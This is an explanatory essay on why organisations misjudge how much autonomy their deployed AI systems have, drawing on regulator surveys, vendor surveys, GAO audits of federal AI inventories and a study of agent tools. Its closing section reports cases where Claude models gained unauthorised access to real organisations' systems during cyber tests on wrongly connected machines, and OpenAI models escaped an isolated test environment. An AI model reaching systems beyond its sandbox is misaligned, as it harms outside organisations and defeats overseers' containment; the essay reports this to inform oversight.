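# Why organisations misjudge how much autonomy their deployed AI has

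## What autonomy means in a deployed system

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which it acts or decides without a person. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, as distinct from the lab or vendor that built it. A deployer may have to describe the system's autonomy to regulators, customers, its board and its own staff. Some deployers understate it by reporting a human review that nobody really carries out, and others overstate it by claiming automation they do not have.

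Suppose an employer buys a tool to score job applicants. The tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a hiring manager sees the marks on a dashboard beside the candidates' answers. The employer calls this "decision support" because the manager chooses who goes forward. In practice, the manager reads the green applications, opens some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. This example is slightly simplified from *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The regulator classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. They fail the UK legal test of meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with authority and competence to really consider the decision and be able to change it before it applies.

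The example involves three kinds of autonomy. Stated autonomy is what the employer, in its documents and through its staff, says the tool does without a person, which here is only scoring. Permitted autonomy is what the system's settings, tools and credentials allow it to do without a person stepping in. If the software cannot send a rejection until the manager presses a button, permitted autonomy is also low. Exercised autonomy is what the system actually does without an effective human check. It is high for the red candidates, because the score determines the outcome and the manager's click does not change it.

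Exercised autonomy can exceed permitted autonomy when a person must approve a system's actions, because the software can register a click but not whether anybody thought about it. A system can also exercise less autonomy than it is permitted. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. It may hold credentials that would let it delete a customer database and never use them. This gap still matters, because no control would stop the agent if it did use them.

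Capability, meaning what a model could do if allowed, is separate from autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make without changing the agent's capability. A strong model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with access only to a calculator has plenty if it runs all day in the background without supervision. The scoring tool may be technically simple, but that doesn't affect how many applicants it screens out.

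Tools are also easy to confuse with autonomy. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, says that configuration sets an agent's autonomy, while tools set the range of actions it can take. An AI's reach is everything it can access through its tools, credentials and network access, and it can be wider than a list of named tools suggests. In Stein's example, a user can give ChatGPT access to their Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser and login details, or code execution and an access token. Somebody who checks only that the Drive tool is off will miss the other routes.

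Ordinary questions to staff conflate what an AI tool can do, what people use it for and how closely they supervise it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews at one software company in which 32 of 33 people on one team said their agent could execute at least one kind of action, such as editing files or running commands. Their answers did not establish whether they used these capabilities or how closely anyone supervised the agent. A different questionnaire asked about human control. Of the ten people who answered, one described unsupervised execution, three described execution with approval, two said no and four were unsure.

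### A property of the deployment

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, treats autonomy as emerging in a deployment from the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design. Suppose two teams use the same coding agent, which by default asks permission before each command. One team keeps the default and reads each request. The other turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. The second team now allows its agent more autonomy, though neither team has changed the model.

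A third team might keep the default and approve every request. Its permitted autonomy matches the first team's, but its exercised autonomy is close to the second's. Exercised autonomy also depends on the model, since a version that stops more often for clarification will do less on its own under identical settings.

A lab cannot tell from a model's test results how autonomous a particular deployment is, and it cannot always tell from its own traffic either. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent seems to run unsupervised, a person may be reviewing its work at a later step inside the customer's systems, where Anthropic cannot see.

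### Five roles for the person

With a common scale, an organisation can compare its AI's stated, permitted and exercised autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines to the levels now used for driving automation. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer constant.

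| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises pages on demand, completes code | Plan and run the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then works in parallel with the user | Change the agent's work or take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user about priorities and sources | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
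| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential step | Approve, reject or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Turns the request into a finished report | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Two managers who both report "consultant level" may be describing nearly opposite arrangements, because different scales use the term differently. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, the consultant is the AI, and it contributes only when a person calls on it.

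A more serious problem is that Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the agent's design, so a level on their scale describes what the builder intended. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4. If the approver approves everything unread, the agent is operating close to level 5. The employer with the scoring tool would probably put the tool at level 1, since the manager appears to run the process, but for the red candidates the manager is closer to an observer.

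The test Feng and colleagues propose has a similar limit. An evaluator starts the agent on a task with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes a chosen accuracy threshold. This measures the least help the agent needs, which is closer to its capability than to the autonomy it exercises. The test doesn't measure how much checking a busy hiring manager does, which an organisation can find out only by observing the deployment.

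One product can also operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It found that a product's ordinary chat may run at level 1 while its "deep research" mode runs at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for office workflows, works at levels 1 to 3 during setup, when a person fills in templates and chooses which actions need approval, with approval on by default. Once the agent is live and an event such as a changed record triggers it, it can run at level 5.

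An employee who remembers the setup screens might honestly answer that a person controls every step. It therefore seems safer to ask about one task in one deployment than about a whole product. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products or watch customers use them, so the index can't be used to answer that question.

### Misjudgement, and what makes it systematic

An organisation misjudges autonomy when its stated autonomy differs from either the permitted or the exercised kind, and how to find the error depends on which. If staff say that an assistant needs approval for every refund, but the settings let it pay small ones without approval, someone can find the gap by reading the settings. If the settings do require approval for every refund, but the approver never checks the requests, reading the settings won't reveal the problem.

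An organisation understates autonomy when its system does more alone, or could do more, than the organisation says, as with the scoring tool. Overstating is the opposite. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and others involved with healthcare AI in the United States, and concluded that systems promoted as autonomous run under near-total human oversight. The interviews are fairly good evidence of inflated marketing, but weaker evidence about exercised autonomy, because they record what people say about oversight and cannot show how carefully anyone checks.

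Random errors are a smaller problem than a shared bias, because averaging many reports reduces only the random errors. Suppose a company wants to know what share of an AI system's recommendations get a real check, and the true figure is 40%. If department heads guess, some too high and some too low, their errors largely cancel and the average of many answers is near 40%. But if they all count a click as a check, and each answer is about 30 points too high, the average will be about 70% even with a thousand answers. More generally, if each reported figure is the truth plus a shared bias *b* and independent random noise, averaging *n* reports shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√*n* but doesn't change *b*.

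Misjudgement is systematic when errors tend in a direction that could be predicted beforehand. That direction can vary between organisations. An employer that faces extra legal duties for automated decisions has a reason to understate its system's autonomy, while a start-up that is raising money on its automation has a reason to overstate it. The average of their errors might be close to zero, even though each was predictable. Gradual change can also produce predictable errors. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes financial firms that relax confirmation steps little by little but still govern the system as the cautious pilot it once was. The four unsure employees in Verì's study are not examples of systematic misjudgement, because not knowing is not an error in either direction.

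### What regulators and incident reports can show

Regulators and incident databases supply much of the detailed evidence on these gaps, and both tend to focus on problem cases. The ICO found that most employers it heard from had mistaken automated decisions for decision support, but it spoke to just over 30 employers, who all took part voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that this was neither an audit nor an investigation. Employers who volunteer may be more careful or more worried than the rest, so the finding does not give a rate for employers in general.

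*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in an incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter (an invented figure), one harm in 64 would appear. Harms that involve hidden autonomy are probably filtered out early, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a score decided the outcome, and the failure looks like human error when a nominal reviewer has signed off.

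A raw count of incidents also depends on how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm and how likely a harm is to be recorded, so a doubling could come from a change in any of these. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, one of the best-known public databases held 1,460 incidents and another held 9,218, though both rely mainly on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that relying on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies.

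*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. In 2023, the database's editors began recording public responses from the developers and deployers involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have one. Most of these entries therefore lack a formal account from the organisation. This also makes stated autonomy hard to study, because there is often little to compare with what the system did.

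Road safety offers a parallel. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports for automated driving and driver assistance, but it cautions that the figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles each maker has on the road or how far they travel. Makers whose cars transmit data automatically can also report sooner than those that wait for customers to complain, so their fleets can look worse than they are.

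One well-documented case is enough to prove that an organisation can misjudge how much autonomy its AI has, and a handful can show how such misjudgements come about. Estimating how common they are requires a known set of deployments, chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong, in which somebody directly measured how much autonomy the AI exercised.

### Explaining the lean, and looking for it

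There are three kinds of explanation for why organisations might misjudge autonomy in a consistent direction. Cognitive explanations concern the reviewer, whose scrutiny can become mere confirmation under organisational pressure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". Information-flow explanations concern facts that never reach the person stating how autonomous the system is. Staufer and colleagues note, for instance, that the company behind an agent-building platform and the business using it cannot fully see each other's part. Incentive explanations concern the rewards for giving one answer over another. UK law, for example, attaches extra safeguards only to decisions that lack meaningful human involvement.

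An internal auditor, for example, might have to establish how much the scoring tool does without an effective human check. The auditor would usually start by asking the people who run the tool, because that takes the least effort. The auditor would also list the organisation's AI systems and what each can access, test whether the review affects any outcomes, and return some months later to see what had changed. Other steps would be to trace reports upward through the organisation and consider who gains from a particular answer.

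## Asking the organisation: what surveys can and cannot show

Unlike an incident database, a survey can reach hundreds of organisations where nothing has gone wrong. The answers describe stated autonomy. How far they also describe permitted or exercised autonomy depends on who answers, how they interpret the questions, what they can see and, for many published surveys, who paid for the survey.

Some of the best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Decision support was the most common use, at 80%. Some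 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement. These shares add up to more than 100%, so firms could evidently report several kinds of use.

That last figure represents about two firms, and the other 98% don't necessarily keep a person in control of every action. An agent that follows predefined rules may work with nobody watching. For example, a bank could let one close every fraud alert below a certain score. An agent that needs approval for certain actions presumably takes the rest alone. The share of firms whose agents do some things unsupervised is therefore probably much closer to half than to 2%. The 80% for decision support also needs some caution, because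 the ICO found many employers using that label for automated decisions.

Another question in the same survey gives firmer evidence of restraint, because respondents could answer it without deciding what "autonomy" means. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew on 118 firms, which reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figures from 2024 and 2026 can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all AI uses, while the second is a share of firms and covers only agents. A few large respondents can also strongly affect shares of systems. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of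 high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey. The regulators caution that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between editions.

### Firms, vendors and regulators

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers more countries and includes views from outside the deploying firms. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. About 52% of the firms were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those were still piloting it. The UK figure is higher, at 80%, but the UK survey came at least six months later, and the Cambridge sample leans towards small firms, with 37% of firms having around 50 employees or fewer.

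In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms and 51% of vendors named the loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. Firms may worry more than regulators because they see how cursory human review has become. However, the Centre describes this risk as the loss of human oversight "and collective forgetting", so some respondents may have been thinking of staff losing their skills. Regulators cared more about explainability, which 79% rated as critical or important to their objectives, while only 37% of firms were concerned about opaque models as an operational risk.

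The three groups also disagreed about who should be responsible for an AI system. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm (38%), but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. This matters for self-reports because a firm that regards the vendor as partly responsible has less reason to find out for itself how the system behaves.

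None of these results compares the views of a firm, its vendor and its regulator on the same system. The results show that the groups have different concerns, but they can't show which group is right about how much the AI does alone. The Centre advises readers to treat reported levels of AI maturity as perceptions, because nobody verified them independently.

### Who answers

A firm's answers to a survey come from the employees who fill it in. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which had money from research funders and help from central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers, and they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They are well placed to answer questions about hiring and investment, but they seem less likely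 to know whether anyone in the claims department reads the AI's approval requests.

The choice of respondent can reverse a result. The executives in that study expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while US employees who answered the same questions expected a 0.5% increase. Some of the difference may arise because the executives came from four countries and the employees from only one, but US executives were, if anything, more optimistic than the others about AI's effect on productivity.

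The available evidence on how executives and staff rate autonomy itself comes from a vendor. Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products, worked with AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 cybersecurity leaders and practitioners in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Respondents rated the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", meaning the security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks and respond to them. Overall, 14% chose "high", for AI that can act independently and take some remediation actions, and 70% chose "medium", for AI that can act with human approval. Among executives, 18% chose "high", while the breakdown by role in Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* chapter shows 9% for both security architects and threat analysts.

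Executives therefore reported high autonomy about twice as often as the people closer to the work. Darktrace suggests that leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners are more realistic. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The published figures do not pair executives with analysts from the same centre, so the two groups may work at different kinds of firms. Only about 8% of the sample, or roughly 120 people, were operators, analysts or incident responders, so the 9% figure represents only about 11 people. The analysts may also give the approvals themselves, which would give them a reason to think those approvals count. The survey question is about what the AI *can* do, so at best it measures permitted autonomy. The gap runs in the opposite direction from the ICO's hiring cases, where employers understated autonomy.

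Survey results also depend on which firms take part. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes the UK regulators' survey as voluntary, and the Cambridge survey was too. The Centre thinks institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If so, both surveys probably overstate how widespread AI is. The effect on reported autonomy is harder to guess, because firms keen on AI may also have thought most about controls.

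### What the words mean

Sinequa, whose parent company ChapsVision sells agentic AI software, surveyed 740 senior leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees in March 2026. According to the summary of its report, *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), 51% had AI agents in live production, but only 13% could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or a chatbot. Neither figure is strong enough evidence that most executives who claim to have agents don't know what one is.

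The 13% comes from a Sinequa survey question about how "agent-washing", the practice of selling chatbots as agents, had affected leaders' trust in AI. One of the four answers was "No impact – can easily tell the difference", and 13% picked it. Another 55% picked "Minor skepticism – vetting takes longer". A leader who can spot a relabelled chatbot but now spends more time doing so would probably have picked "Minor skepticism", so the question does not measure how many leaders can tell the difference.

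The 51% figure conflicts with a chart in the same document, which puts the share of companies with agents in live production at 76%. The gap seems to arise because the chart includes companies in "initial production", while the 51% includes only those that called themselves "scaling" or "mature". But elsewhere the document gives 76% as the share that are scaling or mature.

Sinequa's more specific questions are better evidence of confusion. When leaders chose their most advanced system from a list of six types, only 24% had a system in production that carried out tasks autonomously or combined several agents. Among companies that called themselves scaling or mature, 28% had nothing beyond assistants and chatbots. Sinequa also asked what a system must be able to do to count as an agent. The most common answer, chosen by 55%, was working towards a goal autonomously, and only 42% required the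 use of tools in other systems. Many leaders would apparently call a system an agent even if it can't change a record or send a message. So two companies could both truthfully report "agents in production" when one has a search assistant and the other has software that issues refunds.

"Human oversight" is an equally loose term. Sinequa concludes that 88% of companies' methods for validating agent outputs involve some human review. Only 17% have a person in the loop at every step. The rest of the 88% consists of human reviews of outputs (36%), monitoring dashboards (19%) and spot checks (16%). The total therefore includes both a clerk who reads each payment before it is sent and a manager who checks a dashboard once a week.

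Wording may also explain some of the disagreement between surveys about how common full autonomy is. Token Security, an AI agent security vendor, commissioned one of these surveys from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports the survey's autonomy figures.

| Survey | Who answered | Most autonomous category | Share |
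|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2026, as DIGIT reports | 105 financial firms | Agents start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% of firms |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 financial firms | Fully autonomous decision-making | 2% of AI uses |
| Token Security's survey, as The Paypers reports | Enterprises | Fully autonomous deployments | 13% of organisations |
| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners | AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% of respondents |

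These surveys cover different industries and units, so their results shouldn't be averaged. Even within one survey, the result depends on what counts as autonomous. In Token Security's survey, 13% of organisations had fully autonomous deployments, and another 53% let agents act autonomously on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones. A vendor or journalist could therefore accurately report the share with autonomous agents as 13% or about 66%, depending on whether they include agents that do only some of their work without review.

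### What the respondent can see

Even a well-chosen respondent who understands the question may not have the facts. In the 2026 UK survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems their firm had built, but Wraight reports that only 24% could say the same of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. These systems made up 39% of the total and 53% of those firms rated most material. When a firm describes how much autonomy one of its most important systems has, it may well be repeating what the vendor said.

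Firms were already reporting this problem in 2024, when 46% told the Bank and the FCA that they only partially understood the AI they used. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models. Vendors in the Cambridge survey thought that more than half of their clients had little or no expertise with tools for explaining a model's outputs.

A respondent who cannot observe the system may describe the policy instead. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, while only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic system reviews. At a firm with a policy but no monitoring, the answer "a person approves each action" may accurately describe the policy but give an auditor very little evidence of what happens in practice.

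Another vendor-funded survey allows a rough check on organisations' confidence. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates carried it out for Cequence Security, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 48.5% of organisations were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7% gave agents "least-privilege" access, which limits each agent to what its task requires.

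At least 15.8% of the organisations were very confident without limiting access in this way, since 48.5% were very confident and only 32.7% limited access. Some of them may have had other grounds for confidence, such as a later review of permissions. The sample was also small. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* equates 3.5% with seven organisations, which implies a total of about 200, so 15.8% would be about 32 organisations. Just over 46% of the organisations could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days, so their answers about its autonomy must rest partly on memory or on its design.

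Respondents also can't count agents they don't know about, and those who have never found an agent missing from their list have little reason to doubt it. In Token Security's survey, most enterprises reported strong visibility into their agents, yet 82% had unknown agents in their environments. Okta, which sells identity management, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they had authority to do. The results may differ because "strong visibility" is vague and flattering, so more people will claim it than will vouch for three specific facts.

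### Who paid

Security vendors have an interest in finding that companies can't control their agents. Cequence's survey found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the security vendor Zenity commissioned, found that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The figures may be accurate counts of the answers, but the sponsor has a say in what the survey asks and which result goes in the headline. "Outside its intended scope" could mean anything from opening one extra folder to deleting a database. Sinequa's parent company has a different interest, because buyers who distrust rival "agents" may prefer its own.

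Articles that repeat a survey's figures can also omit its sponsor. Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked* covers the Cequence survey without mentioning Cequence. The title also overstates the data. About two-thirds of organisations did not evaluate an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act, but IT Brew reports that 37.6% evaluated it through periodic policy reviews, which are a kind of check.

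Compare the Cloud then writes that "of those" organisations with an out-of-scope agent, 29% suffered measurable harm and 36% had a near miss. Both figures are almost certainly shares of the whole sample, because SecurityInfoWatch does not limit the 29% to that group, and the two figures add up to 65%, the share of organisations with an out-of-scope agent. If Compare the Cloud were right, only 19% of all organisations would have suffered harm. A reader needs the original report, or at least a second account of it, to notice either problem.

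Regulators' surveys avoid the sales motive, but a firm may still want to look careful to its supervisor. The Bank anonymised and aggregated the results it published in 2024, which stops readers from identifying a firm but needn't reassure a firm worried about the regulators themselves. Unflattering answers are therefore more credible. Three-quarters of respondents did not claim deep knowledge of the third-party AI their firms use, and it is hard to see what they would gain by exaggerating their ignorance to their own regulator. The 2% figure for respondents reporting broadly autonomous agents deserves less weight, because a firm could easily prefer to report a milder category.

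### One system, two sincere answers

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to £100 immediately and puts larger ones in a queue for the customer-service manager to approve. To avoid keeping customers waiting, an engineer has set the software to pay any queued refund that gets no response within an hour. The manager doesn't know this. She approves the requests she finds in the queue and assumes a colleague has dealt with the others.

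In one week the agent pays 1,000 refunds. Of these, 900 are small and average £20. The other 100 average £300, and the manager approves 40 of them before the hour is up. The software pays the remaining 60 on its own.

A surveyor asks the manager whether the system is "human in the loop" or "fully automated". She answers "human in the loop", because every large refund she has seen needed her approval. The engineer, who works from the payment logs, answers "fully automated", because the software can pay any refund without a person and nearly always does. Both answer honestly, but the manager is describing her own work, while the engineer is describing permitted autonomy, which covers every refund.

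The measure of exercised autonomy depends on whether the surveyor counts refunds or their value. The agent paid 960 of the 1,000 refunds (96%) without anybody's approval, but £36,000 of the £48,000 refunded (75%), because the 40 refunds the manager approved included some of the largest. Both percentages are minimums, since she may have approved some refunds without really checking them.

A survey of managers at a hundred identical retailers would find that every retailer keeps a human in the loop, while a survey of engineers at the same retailers would find that none does. Surveying more retailers would not bring the two results closer together, because everyone in each group shares the same bias.

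It would help to ask both people, and to replace the label with questions about a particular week:

- How many refunds did the agent pay?
- How many did a person open before the money left?
- How many of those did the person change or refuse?
- What does the software do if nobody responds?

The engineer can answer the first and last questions from the logs and the settings, and the last answer would probably surprise the manager. The second and third may need records that the retailer doesn't keep, in which case "we don't know" is a more useful answer than either label. Even complete answers wouldn't show how carefully the manager reviewed the 40 refunds she approved. If she changed none of them, she may have checked each one and found it correct, or approved them all without checking, and her own account isn't enough to establish which.

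## Listing the systems and what each can reach

An auditor can ask the retailer precise questions about its refund agent only because somebody knows the agent exists, so the next step is to list every AI system in use and what each can reach. A useful entry names the system, the person responsible for it, the tools it can call, the credentials it uses (such as accounts, passwords and access tokens) and the networks it can connect to. An entry that says only "coding assistant, engineering team" could describe a program that suggests lines of code or one that can delete the customer database.

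An organisation that builds its list from approval forms and purchase records will probably miss many systems. Employees sign up for tools without filling in a form. Suppliers switch on AI features in software that the organisation bought years ago, under contracts that don't mention them. An agent may also work through an employee's account, and the access logs may then show only the employee's name. Stein warns that agents may be hard to tell apart from human users in online settings built for people, and mentions a proposal to give agents their own IDs.

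### What auditors found in government lists

Some of the best public evidence comes from US federal agencies, because the law requires them to keep inventories of their AI uses, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, sometimes checks those inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

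The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Much of that growth was real, since 84 of the 126 uses began between June 2022 and June 2025. But 43 uses had begun before the first list came out and were not added to the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list therefore seems to have left out most of the AI projects then under way, although the IRS later split some entries into several. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing federal requirements. One project, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, began in November 2022 but was not added to the inventory until June 2025.

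GAO also found that some tools were missing altogether. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me, a contractor, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities. The agency's criminal investigators had several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gather online information to help build cases. Officials in charge of missing tools knew that the IRS had rules for AI but didn't realise that the rules covered AI bought through contracts.

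An organisation can check its contracts for AI inside the services it buys, but as of May 2025 the IRS procurement office had not reviewed its existing contracts. Staff there said a keyword search could miss some contracts that involve AI, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. An official who had piloted such searches still thought they were feasible, and the IRS already had software that could search the full text of its contracts.

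Some entries on the list were of little use. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of them. Nearly 10% of uses lacked a status or a life-cycle stage, which show whether a system is running. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with only a name, contacts and a business unit. Officials reasonably preferred a partial entry to none, but nobody could tell from such an entry what the system could reach.

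GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. A single entry covered a model that helps select tax returns for audit in three settings, one in research and two in business units that look for noncompliance. The IRS saw no need for separate entries because the goal was similar in each. GAO preferred separate entries, which seems right for studying autonomy, because staff in one unit may check the model's selections closely while staff in another accept them.

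The Small Business Administration has had a more basic problem. It did not consistently report its AI uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report from May with the same main title. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, and that its first, released in March 2026, listed seven uses. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency kept an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. That year a senator asked the agency why it had left out certain uses when it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

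In an earlier review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. Two inventories also included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Omissions matter more here because every later check will miss a system that isn't on the list, whereas an extra entry only wastes a little of the auditor's time.

Even a complete list can leave out what an auditor needs. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information but gave little detail about how its immigration enforcement tools perform. The IRS requires further documentation before a system goes into operation, such as, according to GAO, the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and the data it uses. Those details help with questions about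 privacy, but an auditor of autonomy would also need to know what the system can change and whose credentials it uses.

These audits can't show what share of its AI a typical organisation overlooks. GAO looked for missing IRS entries by reading documents and interviewing officials, so it found examples rather than a full count. Private companies often have no comparable legal duty or outside auditor, so their lists may be worse, though some will have more staff to compile them than the IRS had in 2025. The vendor-funded survey findings on unknown agents suggest that the problem isn't confined to government.

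The task is also growing. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

### What tools add to an agent's reach

Once an agent is on the list, the auditor needs to know which tools it has. Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers tools that anyone can add to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for searching a calendar and another for adding events. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

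A language model sorted the tools by their direct effect on the world. Perception tools let an agent read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools help it analyse something, such as a biomedical research question. Action tools let it change something outside itself, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time.

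Action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists can't explain the trend. Most of the later growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Counting published tools would miss much of this shift, because only 36% of them were action tools.

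"Use" here means downloads. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but the agent may never have called any of its tools. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and these figures leave out privately hosted copies. They may mostly reflect developers trying servers out, and about 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work.

The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a calendar server offers three tools for reading appointments and seven for changing them. Somebody who installs it and only ever looks up appointments would add three uses of perception tools and seven of action tools. The 65% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often agents act, but better evidence of what they can reach, since the agent in this example could change the calendar. Stein regards the results as a lower bound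 on the actions available to agents, because companies also build private tools that the study could not cover.

The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Yet few financial firms in the UK regulators' survey used agents to initiate payments or planned to. A tool can be widely available without firms choosing to use it, but a firm that doesn't plan to let agents initiate payments still has to check that none of them has gained access to a payment tool.

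A developer can connect a new server to a coding agent by typing a single command, with no purchase and perhaps no approval. The inventory would still list the agent under the right name and owner, but its description of what the agent can reach would be out of date.

Listing a general-purpose tool in an inventory does little to define an agent's reach. A tool that only reads one company's sales figures has an obvious limit, but a browser can reach any site that the network allows and any account that is logged in. An agent that can write and run code can also make tools that nobody has listed. The share of newly published servers that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents come to build their own as needed, and a company's internal list of tools would presumably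 have the same weakness.

### Test machines that were not offline

An organisation can also know that a system exists and what tools it has, and still be wrong about what it can reach. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which tests its Claude models before release to see how well they can attack computer systems. In a common exercise, the model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. To measure the models' full ability, Anthropic runs them without some of the safeguards in the released versions, so the exercise is safe only if they can't reach any real systems.

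Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during test exercises. Anthropic believed that the test machines had no internet access and told the models so in its written instructions. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, some of the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

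Anthropic discovered this by reviewing its own tests, not through an alarm or a complaint. It began the review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems.

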